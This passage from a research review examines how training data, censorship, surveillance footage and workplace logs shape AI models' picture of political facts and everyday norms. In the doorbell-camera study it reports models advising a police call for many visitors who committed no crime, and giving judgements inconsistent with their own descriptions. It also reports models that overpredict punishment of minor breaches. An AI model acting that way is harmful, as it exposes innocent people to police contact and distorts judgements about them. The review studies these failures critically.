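*Model Audit* (2026) covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* (2026) found that the link with press freedom seen in older models also appears in newer ones. Both analyses left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. In the Chinese–English test, this removed 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini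 3.1 Pro.

The gap between languages was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer won only 59% of comparisons about China. This is not a sign of neutrality, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* (2026) therefore compared models directly. It gave each combination of model and language a score λ, chosen to fit

odds that i's answer is more favourable than j's = e^(λᵢ − λⱼ)

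On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro would win about 98% of comparisons with an average model on questions about China, or odds of about 40 to 1. A test that compares a model's answers in two languages can miss bias that is equally strong in both.

According to *Memorization Evidence* (2026), newer models also complete more of the state's phrases from memory. Changes in the test may explain some of that increase. The researchers let newer models write up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and accepted a match anywhere in the output, which gave those models more chances to succeed. They also told the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it.

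### One language in two scripts

Chinese and English differ in so many ways that comparisons between them are hard to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the language the same and changing only the characters. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones and have had far less online censorship. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but computers store many of the characters as different symbols, so a model can associate each script with different text.

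The researchers asked seven models to "Tell me about" 582 keywords censored in China, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects. They also asked about 491 random nouns that censors have no reason to remove, and repeated each question ten times. If answers in the two scripts differed only on sensitive subjects, general cultural differences would be an unlikely cause.

When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters, for example, ChatGPT described their language, farming and festivals and mentioned some tension with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional characters, it described mass detention and accused the Chinese government of genocide.

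To score the answers, the team trained a classifier to tell Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles. The classifier might have learned only the encyclopedias' styles, so they tested it on news. It labelled 93% of 3,007 Chinese state media articles as censored and 87% of 2,032 articles from the *New York Times* Chinese edition as uncensored, an overall accuracy of 91%. The team also measured how often models refused to answer, how opinionated the answers were (positive plus negative sentiment), and how strongly word embeddings trained on the answers linked each subject with praise or criticism.

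The table shows the results for questions asked in Chinese. "Also for nouns" marks a difference that was also statistically significant for the random nouns, and so probably has causes other than censorship.

| Model | Refused more often in | More opinionated in Traditional | More "censored" answers in Simplified | Stronger associations in Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Simplified | Yes, also for nouns | Yes | Yes |
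| GPT-4o Mini | Traditional | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Traditional | Yes, also for nouns | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Simplified | No | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.2 | No clear difference | No | Yes, also for nouns | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Traditional | Yes | No | Yes, also for nouns |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Traditional, also for nouns | No | No | Yes, also for nouns |

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that every model showed censorship bias, but the evidence is uneven. It is fairly good for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, but for Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every difference in the table also appeared for random nouns. The classifier labelled almost none of both Claude models' Simplified Chinese answers as censored but many of their Traditional ones, which is the opposite of what the researchers expected.

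Refusals are the weakest of the four measures. The researchers counted a difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias, and overall the models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850).

The method as a whole has two problems, which work in opposite directions. Writers in Taiwan have their own political views, which could widen the gap between answers in Simplified and Traditional characters even without censorship. But the Llama experiment showed that articles in Simplified characters also affect answers in Traditional ones, which would narrow the gap.

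### How much comes from the developer?

A state can influence a model through regulation as well as through text. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering many such services to the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations for each model.

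The Chinese models refused far more often than the American ones. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Every model tested in both languages refused less often in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. This suggests that Chinese training text isn't the main reason for the refusals, because if it were, the Chinese models should have answered much more freely in English.

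Weaker technology could also make a model refuse, so Pan and Xu looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects people in China can discuss in public. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on these questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, though its academic origins may be the reason.

Refusing to answer is different from giving a favourable answer, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from Waight and colleagues. But that team also compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found DeepSeek's answer more favourable to China for 99% of questions, in both languages. GPT-4o's Chinese answers were more favourable than its English ones 84% of the time. On this measure too, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of language.

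A gap between Chinese and American models can't, by itself, be traced to a particular stage of development. Chinese rules cover training data as well as answers, and Pan and Xu quote a regulator's report that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources". A Chinese developer may therefore train a model on more heavily sanitized text and then also teach it to refuse.

### Missing text is harder to detect

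The studies are much better at detecting text that a state added than text that it removed or discouraged people from writing.

| Evidence | Text the state added | Text that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from two encyclopedias | Contributes to the differences | Also contributes, and is visible in the lack of links to dissidents |
| Matching passages in CulturaX | Detected | Undetectable |
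| Phrases completed from memory | Detected | Undetectable |
| Extra pretraining of Llama | Tested directly | Not tested |
| Chinese against English, and the 37 countries | Combined with missing text | Combined with added text |
| Simplified against Traditional characters | Combined with missing text | Combined, though neutral answers may be a sign of it |
| Refusals by Chinese models | Not measured | Hard to distinguish from a developer's rules |

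A wrong answer can be as hard to interpret as a refusal. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The developer's filters may have blocked the real answer, or the training data may have contained so little about him that the model made one up.

None of these studies ran the reverse of the Llama experiment, which would take an uncensored corpus, delete the text that censors would remove, and train a model on the rest. That would be difficult because the researchers would have to know what censors remove. Yang and Roberts similarly argued that correcting a corpus is difficult because it is hard to work out afterwards which views are missing.

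Text in other languages can partly fill the gaps. A model trained on little Simplified Chinese text about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings can still learn about them from English or Traditional Chinese text. Ahmed and colleagues found that asking in English for an answer in Chinese reduced censorship bias in most models, especially as measured by their classifier, but did not remove it. A model may therefore have learned what the censors removed and still be less likely to mention it in some languages.

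### From politics to manners

All these studies measured how models treat political subjects. None covered everyday norms, such as those about loud phone calls on trains, so applying the results to those norms is an inference.

The control comparisons give some reason to expect a weaker effect on norms. State wording was much less common in documents about football and the weather than in documents about leaders. Chinese and American models differed less on less sensitive questions, and several of the differences between scripts disappeared for random nouns. This evidence is also indirect, however, because football and random nouns are not norms.

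Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text on one subject, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. An official campaign for good manners could fit that description, though ordinary stories about litter don't. If every newspaper printed the same praise for citizens who scold litterers, a model might learn that scolding is common and admired. The researchers also found signs that public health information on vaccine schedules influences models, so the subject needn't be political.

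Missing text could be a bigger problem for everyday norms than for politics. Foreign journalists write about Tiananmen Square, but few describe how neighbours in a Chinese town deal with someone who dumps rubbish. If local accounts disappear, there may be little in other languages to replace them. Censors would have no reason to remove most of these accounts, but they may remove those in which people protest together, because Pan and Xu note that reports of collective action are largely absent from Chinese digital text. A model trained on what remains might learn how one neighbour confronts another but underestimate how often a whole street complains to the authorities.

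## What do models learn from cameras, vehicles and workplace logs?

If a neighbour sees someone dump rubbish and walks past, there is no text for a censor to remove or a model to learn from, but a camera over the street would record it. In the litter example, footage gave a far more accurate rate of confrontation than written accounts did. But models rarely learn from everything a camera records. People choose the footage and often label it, and their choices can bring back much of the distortion that the camera avoided.

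### How a camera system learns what is normal

Video anomaly detection automatically finds unusual events in footage, so a guard doesn't have to watch every screen. For a single fixed camera, developers usually collect footage that contains only normal events and train a model on it. The model then flags whatever differs enough from that footage.

Ramachandra and Jones (2019), in *Street Scene*, proposed a simple method. They divide the video into patches, each covering a small part of the picture for a few frames, and store a varied set of examples from the normal footage. In outline, a new patch x gets the score

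score(x) = min d(x, e) over all stored examples e

Here d measures how different two patches are. If x resembles any stored example, its score is low. The model has no information about law, manners or danger, so a burglar and a woman with an umbrella can both score high because the normal footage contains nobody like them.

The choice of footage therefore defines what is normal. Ramachandra and Jones built the Street Scene dataset from daytime video of a two-lane street with bike lanes and pavements, using about 63 minutes for training and 163 for testing. They wanted unstaged anomalies, so they chose training sequences in which everyone happened to meet a list of conditions. Pedestrians walk, jog or push a pushchair in one direction along the pavement, get in or out of a car, or stop at a parking meter. Cars keep to their lanes and park legally, and cyclists ride the right way in the bike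 lane. The table sorts the 205 "abnormal" events in the test footage by whether they might break a traffic or parking rule, a distinction the dataset doesn't make.

| Might break a traffic or parking rule | Events | Usually lawful | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaywalking | 61 | Loitering | 36 |
| Cyclist outside the bike lane | 42 | Dog on the pavement | 11 |
| Car outside its lane | 10 | Worker in the bushes | 8 |
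| Cyclist on the pavement | 7 | Pedestrian turning back | 6 |
| U-turn | 5 | Opening a car boot | 4 |
| Illegal parking | 5 | Getting out of a car on the street | 3 |
| Skateboarder in the bike lane | 2 | Sitting on a bench | 2 |
| Car turning from a parking space | 1 | Parking officer ticketing a car | 1 |
| Motorcycle driving onto the pavement | 1 | | |

About a third of the events would seem harmless to most people. One is a parking officer writing a ticket, so the dataset labels both breaking a rule and enforcing it as abnormal.

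Jaywalking occurred on this street about once every 2.7 minutes in the test footage, and about once every 3.7 minutes across the test and training footage combined, but the training footage contains none. In the selection formula, r is close to 1 because the camera recorded almost everything, while k is zero for jaywalking because of the sequences the developers chose. A model fitted to this footage learns a pattern of normal behavior that excludes jaywalking. That is reasonable for a system meant to alert a guard, but the pattern does not describe how people actually cross the road.

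Other datasets define abnormal behaviour differently. *NWPU Campus dataset*, by Cao, Lu and colleagues, lists 28 kinds of abnormal event across 43 scenes, including littering, loitering, protest, crossing a lawn and dogs. Some, such as cycling on a footpath, count as abnormal only in certain scenes. The 12 hours of training footage contain nothing classed as abnormal, so a model trained on them has no examples of littering or of how bystanders respond to it. The test videos do include littering, but people performed most of the abnormal acts for the camera, so any reactions in them are poor evidence about real bystanders.

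*A Day on Campus* (Mantini, Li and Shah, 2020) relies on frequency instead. Its dataset is a 24-hour recording of a university campus, and the dataset's website, *ADOC*, defines anomalies as statistically rare events. This is closer to a descriptive norm, but it classes ordinary activities as anomalies, including 58 conversations, someone on a mobility scooter, and 238 people riding bikes, or about ten an hour. A system that treats rare events as suspicious would flag a disabled person for riding a mobility scooter.

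Labellers also have to decide when an abnormal event begins. In *SENSE-VAD* (2026), a dataset for self-driving cars, one abnormal event is a child moving away from a guardian. The abnormal part starts only when their paths clearly diverge, and labellers mark any ambiguous frame as normal. By contrast, the benchmark in *ESOM* (2026) gives each video several definitions of "abnormal" and tests whether a model's answer fits the given definition. This makes the site's choice of definition explicit rather than implicit in the training footage.

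### Borrowing a language model's idea of normal

Many newer systems rely on what a large language model has already learned about what is normal, not only on training footage. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 anomaly detection papers from major conferences in 2024 and 2025, and 16 of them took this approach. Any bias the language model picked up from text could then affect how a camera system judges people.

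Mumcu and colleagues argue that these systems mostly recognise familiar kinds of trouble, such as fights and burglaries, and miss what matters in a particular place. For example, a fight in a boxing ring is normal, but a fight between spectators is not. They tested this by running systems designed for many scenes on Street Scene. The scores below are the chance that a system rates a randomly chosen abnormal frame as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

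| System | UCF-Crime, videos of crimes and accidents from many cameras | Street Scene |
|---|---|---|
| VADTree, no training on the task | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EventVAD, no training on the task | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| LAVAD, no training on the task | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Two systems fitted to the street itself | Not applicable | 0.67 |

Another system, VERA, scored 0.86 on UCF-Crime but labelled every frame of Street Scene as normal, even though its training had included the test set's abnormal videos.

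These results support the claim that what counts as normal depends on the place, although Jones also helped create Street Scene, and even the best systems did only moderately well on it. They don't show that language models have a wrong idea of street life. A system that didn't flag jaywalking or a dog on the pavement as unusual would do badly on this test, even though many pedestrians would also consider those things normal.

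### Should the police be called?

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested more directly how language models judge real footage. They selected 928 videos from a collection of 519,027 public posts on Neighbors, a social network mainly about crime and safety where residents share footage from Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras. The videos were recorded in 2019 around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York, and each showed one person. Paid annotators classified 39% of the videos as showing theft or a break-in, including attempts. In the rest, the person came to the door and waited, left or talked to the resident.

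The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten still frames from each video and told the models that the frames showed "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". They asked in one prompt whether a crime was happening and in another whether the police should be called, and ran each prompt three times per video.

| Model | Said a crime was happening | Advised calling the police, all videos | Advised it when annotators saw no crime | Advised it when annotators saw a crime |
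|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 12% | 35–42%, depending on the neighbourhood |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 39% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% | 43% | 47% |

The last figures for Gemini and Claude can be calculated from the study's counts. The GPT-4 figures leave out the model's refusals, which made up 81% of its responses to the police question, so they cover an unusual subset of videos.

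Jain and colleagues then estimated how each feature of a video changed the chance of a "yes" with the others held constant. Night-time raised it by 33 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-4, breaking into a home raised it by 60 points compared with waiting at the door. For Gemini, leaving the door at once had about as large an effect (32 points) as theft or a break-in (23 to 30). Claude's answers hardly differed between people waiting at a door and people breaking through it, and it was 26 points less likely to recommend the police when someone broke into a car. Together, the features, including the neighbourhood, explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' advice.

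The person's skin tone made little difference, but the neighbourhood mattered, even though the prompts did not mention it. With other features held constant, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in areas with more white residents. But in the raw figures for videos of crimes, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in mostly white areas (65% of the time) than elsewhere (52%).

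The researchers call such results "norm inconsistency", meaning that a model applies different norms to similar situations, or makes judgements that don't fit its own description of the facts. In one case, GPT-4 described a person at a door as reading papers and answered that no crime was happening. When asked whether to call the police, it recommended calling them because the person might be stealing mail. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since people sometimes call the police to prevent a crime. The high rates of recommending a police call for videos without a crime are stronger evidence of a problem. However, the study had no human comparison. Jain and colleagues thought it unlikely that residents would call the police so often, but left testing this to future work.

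Calling the police about someone waiting at a door is a severe response when that person may not have broken any norm. Similarly, Rai and colleagues found that models predict more punishment than people do, but the Ring study asked what should happen, not what people would do. The phrase "an unfamiliar person" may also have made the models more suspicious. The study did not examine the models' training data, so it can't show whether the advice came from crime-heavy text about doorbell cameras, cautious post-training or difficulty in reading still frames.

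The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still uses that GPT-4 exchange as its example of norm inconsistency. The percentages date from early 2024, and developers have replaced all three models several times since then, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

### How much computer vision serves surveillance

Detecting a person at a door is a typical use of computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) measured how often computer vision research contributes to surveillance. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Among papers cited in any patent, the share cited in at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of papers cited in surveillance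 patents rose more than fivefold, partly because patents cited more papers overall.

The paper broadly defines a surveillance patent as one that contains at least one word from a list of terms for human bodies, body parts, the spaces people use, or other personal data. The researchers checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words, but a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians could still qualify. A citation in a patent also doesn't mean that anyone built the device.

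*Nature* published the study in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*. Nature Asia's press release (2025) repeats the fivefold rise and reports that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in a random sample extracted data about humans. This is good evidence that the field is largely about observing people. It is only background to what models learn about norms, because the study traces how research is used in surveillance products, not how surveillance footage gets into training corpora.

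### Copying drivers

Developers of self-driving cars instead use records of conduct to teach a machine how to act. In imitation learning, a model learns to predict what a human driver did in each situation, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Unlike anecdotes, vehicle logs mostly record uneventful driving, because the recorder runs for the whole journey.

This makes logs a good record of ordinary driving but a poor source on emergencies. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) describes a driving model trained on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. Imitation alone could work well in easy situations that the data covered thoroughly, but it often fell short on safety. Adding reinforcement learning, in which a model also learns from rewards for its own actions, reduced failures in the hardest scenarios by over 38%.

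In principle, a model that copies drivers will also copy any unlawful habit that most of them share, because it is trained to match what people did, whether or not it was legal. But the source of a habit can't be identified from the car's behaviour alone. A car may tend to drive slightly above the speed limit because it learned to from human drivers, because engineers set a rule that permits it, or because it was rewarded for making progress. Researchers could retrain the model without the speeding examples and see whether the habit disappears, since it would remain if an engineer had programmed it.

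Human judgement also enters the data through labelling. TechSpot describes an office in Utah where hundreds of workers review footage from Tesla cars running Full Self-Driving, the company's driving software, and tag everything from routine driving to critical failures. Tesla uses the videos to train its neural networks. According to Carrier Management (2026), the workers mark examples of good and bad driving and pass problems on to engineers. Much of this material therefore records how the software drove and what the labellers thought of it, rather than how people drive.

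Carrier Management's interviews with nine former labellers and a former engineer also indicate that the software had recently struggled with basic tasks, such as stopping for school buses. Poor perception or too few examples of school buses could cause this failure, so the failure alone is not evidence that the software copied bad habits from people.

### Logging how employees use computers

Meta tried to collect a similar record of office work. In April 2026, it told employees about the Model Capability Initiative, a programme that logged their keystrokes and mouse movements to help train AI agents that operate computers. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, quotes the company as saying that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. An internal announcement gave dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts as examples of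 what models still handled badly. Meta said that it wouldn't use the data for anything else.

Employees could not opt out at first. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), more than 1,800 eventually signed a petition to end the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared it would help build their replacements. In early June, Meta let employees pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a permanent exemption, though Hale, in *'We have heard your concerns'* (2026), doubted that Meta would grant every request.

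Meta paused the programme soon afterwards. On 22 June, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that the programme had made sensitive data visible to the whole company. Business Standard says the exposed data included private conversations. The programme was still suspended two months later, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed.

Pausing removes particular kinds of activity from the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee spends 36 hours a week on routine work and 4 hours on private or sensitive tasks, and pauses the logging for 3 of those 4 hours. Those tasks make up 10% of the week but less than 3% of the log (1 hour out of 37). An agent trained on such logs would have few examples of how people handle a medical form or a complaint about a manager, where discretion matters most. But this gap might be visible,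 unlike the one left when censors delete text. If the log marks each pause, developers can see how much time is missing, though not what the person was doing.

People who ask for an exemption probably care more about privacy than their colleagues, and their habits would be missing from the data. Making the programme voluntary would skew the sample further. Even a complete log would cover only one technology company, whose staff may treat email, deadlines and each other differently from people in a hospital or a council office.

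Knowing about the logging can change what people do even if they never pause it. An employee might move a personal chat to a phone, or raise a doubt about a project in the corridor instead of in writing. Meta could dismiss the employees it was logging, and staff were expecting more layoffs. Their reaction therefore seems likely to have been stronger than the modest reaction to the Snowden disclosures, and it probably grew once they learned that colleagues could see the data.

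How much this matters depends on what the model is supposed to learn. People have little reason to use a dropdown menu differently when their clicks are logged, so the data could suit Meta's stated purpose quite well. The same logs would be much less reliable evidence of how bluntly colleagues disagree, how often they waste time, or whether they point out a superior's mistake. An agent that writes messages as well as clicking on menus could learn both software use and workplace behavior from the same recording.

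Meta has not said how it used the data or whether it trained any model on them, so the programme provides no evidence of an effect on a trained model. Some of the camera and driving studies trained models on recorded conduct, but none compared a model trained on people who knew about the recording with one trained on people who did not. Meta could train one agent on logs from before it introduced the pause option and another on logs from the weeks after, then compare how they handle a personal email or a colleague's error. That would measure the effect of pausing, but not of being watched, because employees knew about the logging in both periods.

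## How accurate is the models' picture of everyday norms?

Nobody has yet traced ordinary conduct from a log or forum post to what a trained model predicts about people. Researchers can instead ask a trained model and people the same questions about norms and compare their answers. This is a form of value probing, which means inferring a model's values or beliefs about norms from its answers or internal states. Value probing can reveal that a model's picture of norms is skewed even when the developer keeps the training corpus secret, but it can't by itself show what caused the skew.

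### Rating 555 everyday scenarios

The best evidence against a serious skew is that models are very good at estimating what people consider appropriate. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used a survey that combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and talking on the phone, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. The 555 American participants each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

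The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of the variance in the real averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average. Every one of the 555 participants was further from the averages. Three later models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) explained 82% to 91% of the variance and came closer to the averages than at least 98% of participants.

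The comparison with individuals is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models estimated the average. Someone who knows exactly what others think, but disagrees, counts as inaccurate. The survey's precision gives a rough idea of how much people disagreed. The standard error of a typical scenario's average was 0.32 points, so

spread of individual ratings ≈ 0.32 × √40 ≈ 2 points

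If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, individual ratings will differ from the group's mean by about 1.6 points on average, even if everyone knows that mean.

A follow-up by the same team, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed this problem by giving 320 people the same task as the models. Six models still clearly beat the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if a behaviour were simply right or wrong, even though the task was to estimate an average.

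The models did tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In the first study, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of about 0.49. Averaging several estimates cancels independent errors but not shared ones. If n models have equally large errors with correlation ρ, then averaging their estimates leaves this share of a single model's error variance:

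ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

Averaging four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.49 leaves 62% of a single model's error variance, compared with 25% if the errors were independent. Consistent with this, the follow-up found that pooling models helped little, pooling people helped a great deal, and pooling both worked best.

A skew shared by all the training corpora would lead the models to make the same errors, but some of the largest errors have other likely explanations. Americans rated reading in church 6.4 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Strimling and colleagues think that participants pictured people reading hymns or scripture, while the models treated reading as a private distraction. A skewed record is a more plausible explanation for the error on kissing at the movies, which Americans rated 4.6 on average and GPT-4.5 estimated at 7.4. The researchers suggest that books and films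 show the romance more often than the irritation of people nearby, which would be a reporting bias unrelated to surveillance or moderation.

The study also covers only injunctive norms, meaning what people consider appropriate. A model could score perfectly and still be wrong about how many people drop litter or what strangers do when they see it. Explained variance is also unaffected by a uniform shift, so the 89% figure would be the same if the model rated everything one point too low.

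### What people expect after a breach

Rai and colleagues tested the metanorms directly. Their dataset, NormReact, contains 450 violations, about 90 for each of five broad kinds of moral concern. In one, James wears his friend's and brother's underwear. Each rater read three descriptions and chose responses for different onlookers. The options were to do nothing, gossip, confront the person verbally or physically, inform an authority, stay away, praise the person or celebrate.

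Six models answered the same questions. Three were commercial (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and three were smaller models that anyone can download (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B). Overall, they predicted punishment in many cases where people expected no one to act.

| Onlookers | People's answers: do nothing | People's answers: confront | How the models differed |
|---|---|---|---|
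| Family and close friends | 22% | 35% | Too much gossip and verbal confrontation |
| Coworkers, acquaintances and distant friends | 38% | 12.5% | Too much of both, with the downloadable models overpredicting gossip by up to 66% |
| Strangers | 60% | 8% | Too much punishment overall, although the commercial models and GPT-OSS moved towards inaction |

The 66% is apparently in percentage points, since Rai and colleagues say the change made gossip the dominant response rather than a moderate one. The models switched from gossip to verbal confrontation when asked what onlookers should do instead of what they would do. People preferred restraint in both cases. They expected a fair amount of gossip but didn't approve of it.

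To score the models, the researchers grouped the five kinds of punishment together and calculated an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted punishments that people also expected, and recall is the share of expected punishments that the model predicted. The six models averaged 0.48 when predicting what strangers would do. The paper gives two sets of averages for closer onlookers, 0.8 and 0.7 in one passage and 0.69 and 0.56 in another, but both sets are clearly higher.

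Some of that drop may come from how the score is calculated. A program that always predicted punishment would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of cases in which people expected punishment. It would score 0.88 if that share were 78% and 0.57 if it were 40%. A lower score for strangers therefore doesn't prove that the models have learned less about strangers.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 expected too much punishment for the violations, but not because they judged them too harshly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the wrongness of the violations much as people did, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated them as less wrong. The NormReact results are therefore consistent with those from the 555 scenarios, because a model can judge accurately what people disapprove of and still mispredict what they do next.

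Human raters often expected disapproval without punishment. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 47% of the emotions they expected from close friends and family, and 65% of those they expected from strangers. Yet they expected strangers to be the most likely to do nothing. Raters expected punishment to increase gradually as emotions grew stronger, but in several models' answers, punishment became almost certain at a moderate level of emotion.

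A model trained on written records might well link being angry this tightly to saying so, because people who are angry but walk on usually leave no incident to describe. But this is only an inference from the pattern of answers, because Rai and colleagues did not examine any training text.

### Breaches from Reddit, answers from a survey

NormReact takes its scenarios from an older dataset, Social Chemistry 101. According to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025), that dataset draws on two Reddit forums, the advice column *Dear Abby* and a collection of short everyday stories. One of the forums is for confessions, and in the other people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. Rai and colleagues say their own scenarios come from Reddit.

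Most of the breaches in NormReact are therefore ones that somebody thought worth writing about, and people rarely write about something as minor as a dropped wrapper. The people in the study read the same scenarios as the models, so the choice of breaches can't by itself explain why the models were harsher, but it could still affect people and models differently. Models have probably trained on threads like these, in which many commenters condemn the writer. A scenario that resembles such a thread may lead a model to predict the commenters' reactions instead of those of people at the scene. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with breaches sampled from diaries or street footage.

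The survey answers are also limited because they record what raters expected onlookers to do, not what onlookers did. Rai and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how much others enforce norms, much as platform users overestimate how many accounts post abuse. If these raters did so, strangers do nothing in more than 60% of cases, and the models are even further from real conduct than from the survey. A model that matched the raters perfectly would have learned what people expect of each other, including their mistaken expectations.

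Models also match some groups of people more closely than others. Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 older models how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101, then compared the answers with those of 100 American annotators. Nine models were closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those in their thirties. The results by income were less consistent. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but three, including GPT-4o, were closest to those earning under $30,000. The age pattern would be consistent with younger people writing more of the training text. But with only 100 annotators, some of these groups must have been very small.

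### Would monitoring or moderation make the picture harsher?

The processes that shape a corpus don't all bias models in the same direction, so the direction of the models' errors is a clue to what caused them.

| Possible cause | Likely effect on the punishment a model predicts |
|---|---|
| People write up confrontations more often than silence | Too much |
| The angriest people post the most | Too much |
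| Moderators and filters remove abusive posts | Less, or more polite |
| People who fear monitoring avoid arguments in writing | Less |
| Post-training rewards firm moral answers | Too much |

To explain why models' picture of everyday norms is too harsh, Rai and colleagues suggest that corpora contain too much outrage and too little everyday restraint, that post-training favours decisive answers, and that safety policies encourage open condemnation. They do not list moderation as a cause. Removing angry posts would normally make a model's picture gentler, so the harshness is poor evidence that moderators caused the skew.

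Moderation could still have an effect that reporting bias hides. In the litter example, confrontation was still heavily over-represented after moderators deleted half the accounts of it. A model trained on that corpus would be too harsh, though less so than if the moderators had deleted nothing. A researcher looking at its errors might suspect reporting bias but would see no sign of the deletions.

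The excess of gossip is harder to explain, and the simple selection model would not have predicted it. If public text contains too little gossip because people mostly gossip in private, a model that simply reflected its corpus should underpredict it. Yet the downloadable models' largest overestimate was for gossip among acquaintances. Perhaps novels and advice columns make up for the missing private conversations. A corpus also contains millions of Reddit posts complaining about absent friends, which are a kind of gossip too.

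### Ninety societies that look too similar

The 555 scenarios covered only the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) extended the comparison to 90 societies. More than 25,000 people had rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in each of 10 situations) on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

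They first checked whether the models made societies differ enough. For each scenario, they calculated

compression = spread of the model's estimates across societies / spread of the survey averages across societies

Here "spread" is the standard deviation, and a value of 1 would mean that the model's societies differ as much as real ones. The four models averaged between 0.43 and 0.49. Correcting for small-sample noise in the survey raises that range to between 0.47 and 0.54, so the models show roughly half of the real variation.

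The models also often misjudged which societies are more or less tolerant of a behaviour. For each scenario, the researchers correlated a model's estimates with the survey results across societies. The average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after correcting for noise in both the estimates and the survey.

A model that has learned the norms societies share, but guesses at the differences, can still be roughly right about most individual countries, because societies agree about a lot. In *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the survey's organisers stress how consistent the ratings were and describe the cultural differences as subtle.

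All four models were also slightly too strict, rating behaviour as less acceptable than people did by an average of 0.19 points (Claude Opus 4.6) to 0.64 points (GPT-5.4) on a scale five points wide. Explained variance doesn't measure a uniform shift like this. The shift is in the same direction as the excess punishment in NormReact but much milder.

Eriksson and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the compression. Within each society, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did, so the models weren't just avoiding extreme numbers. Asking GPT-5 about university students, who made up about 70% of the survey's participants, hardly improved its correlations (0.30 instead of 0.28).

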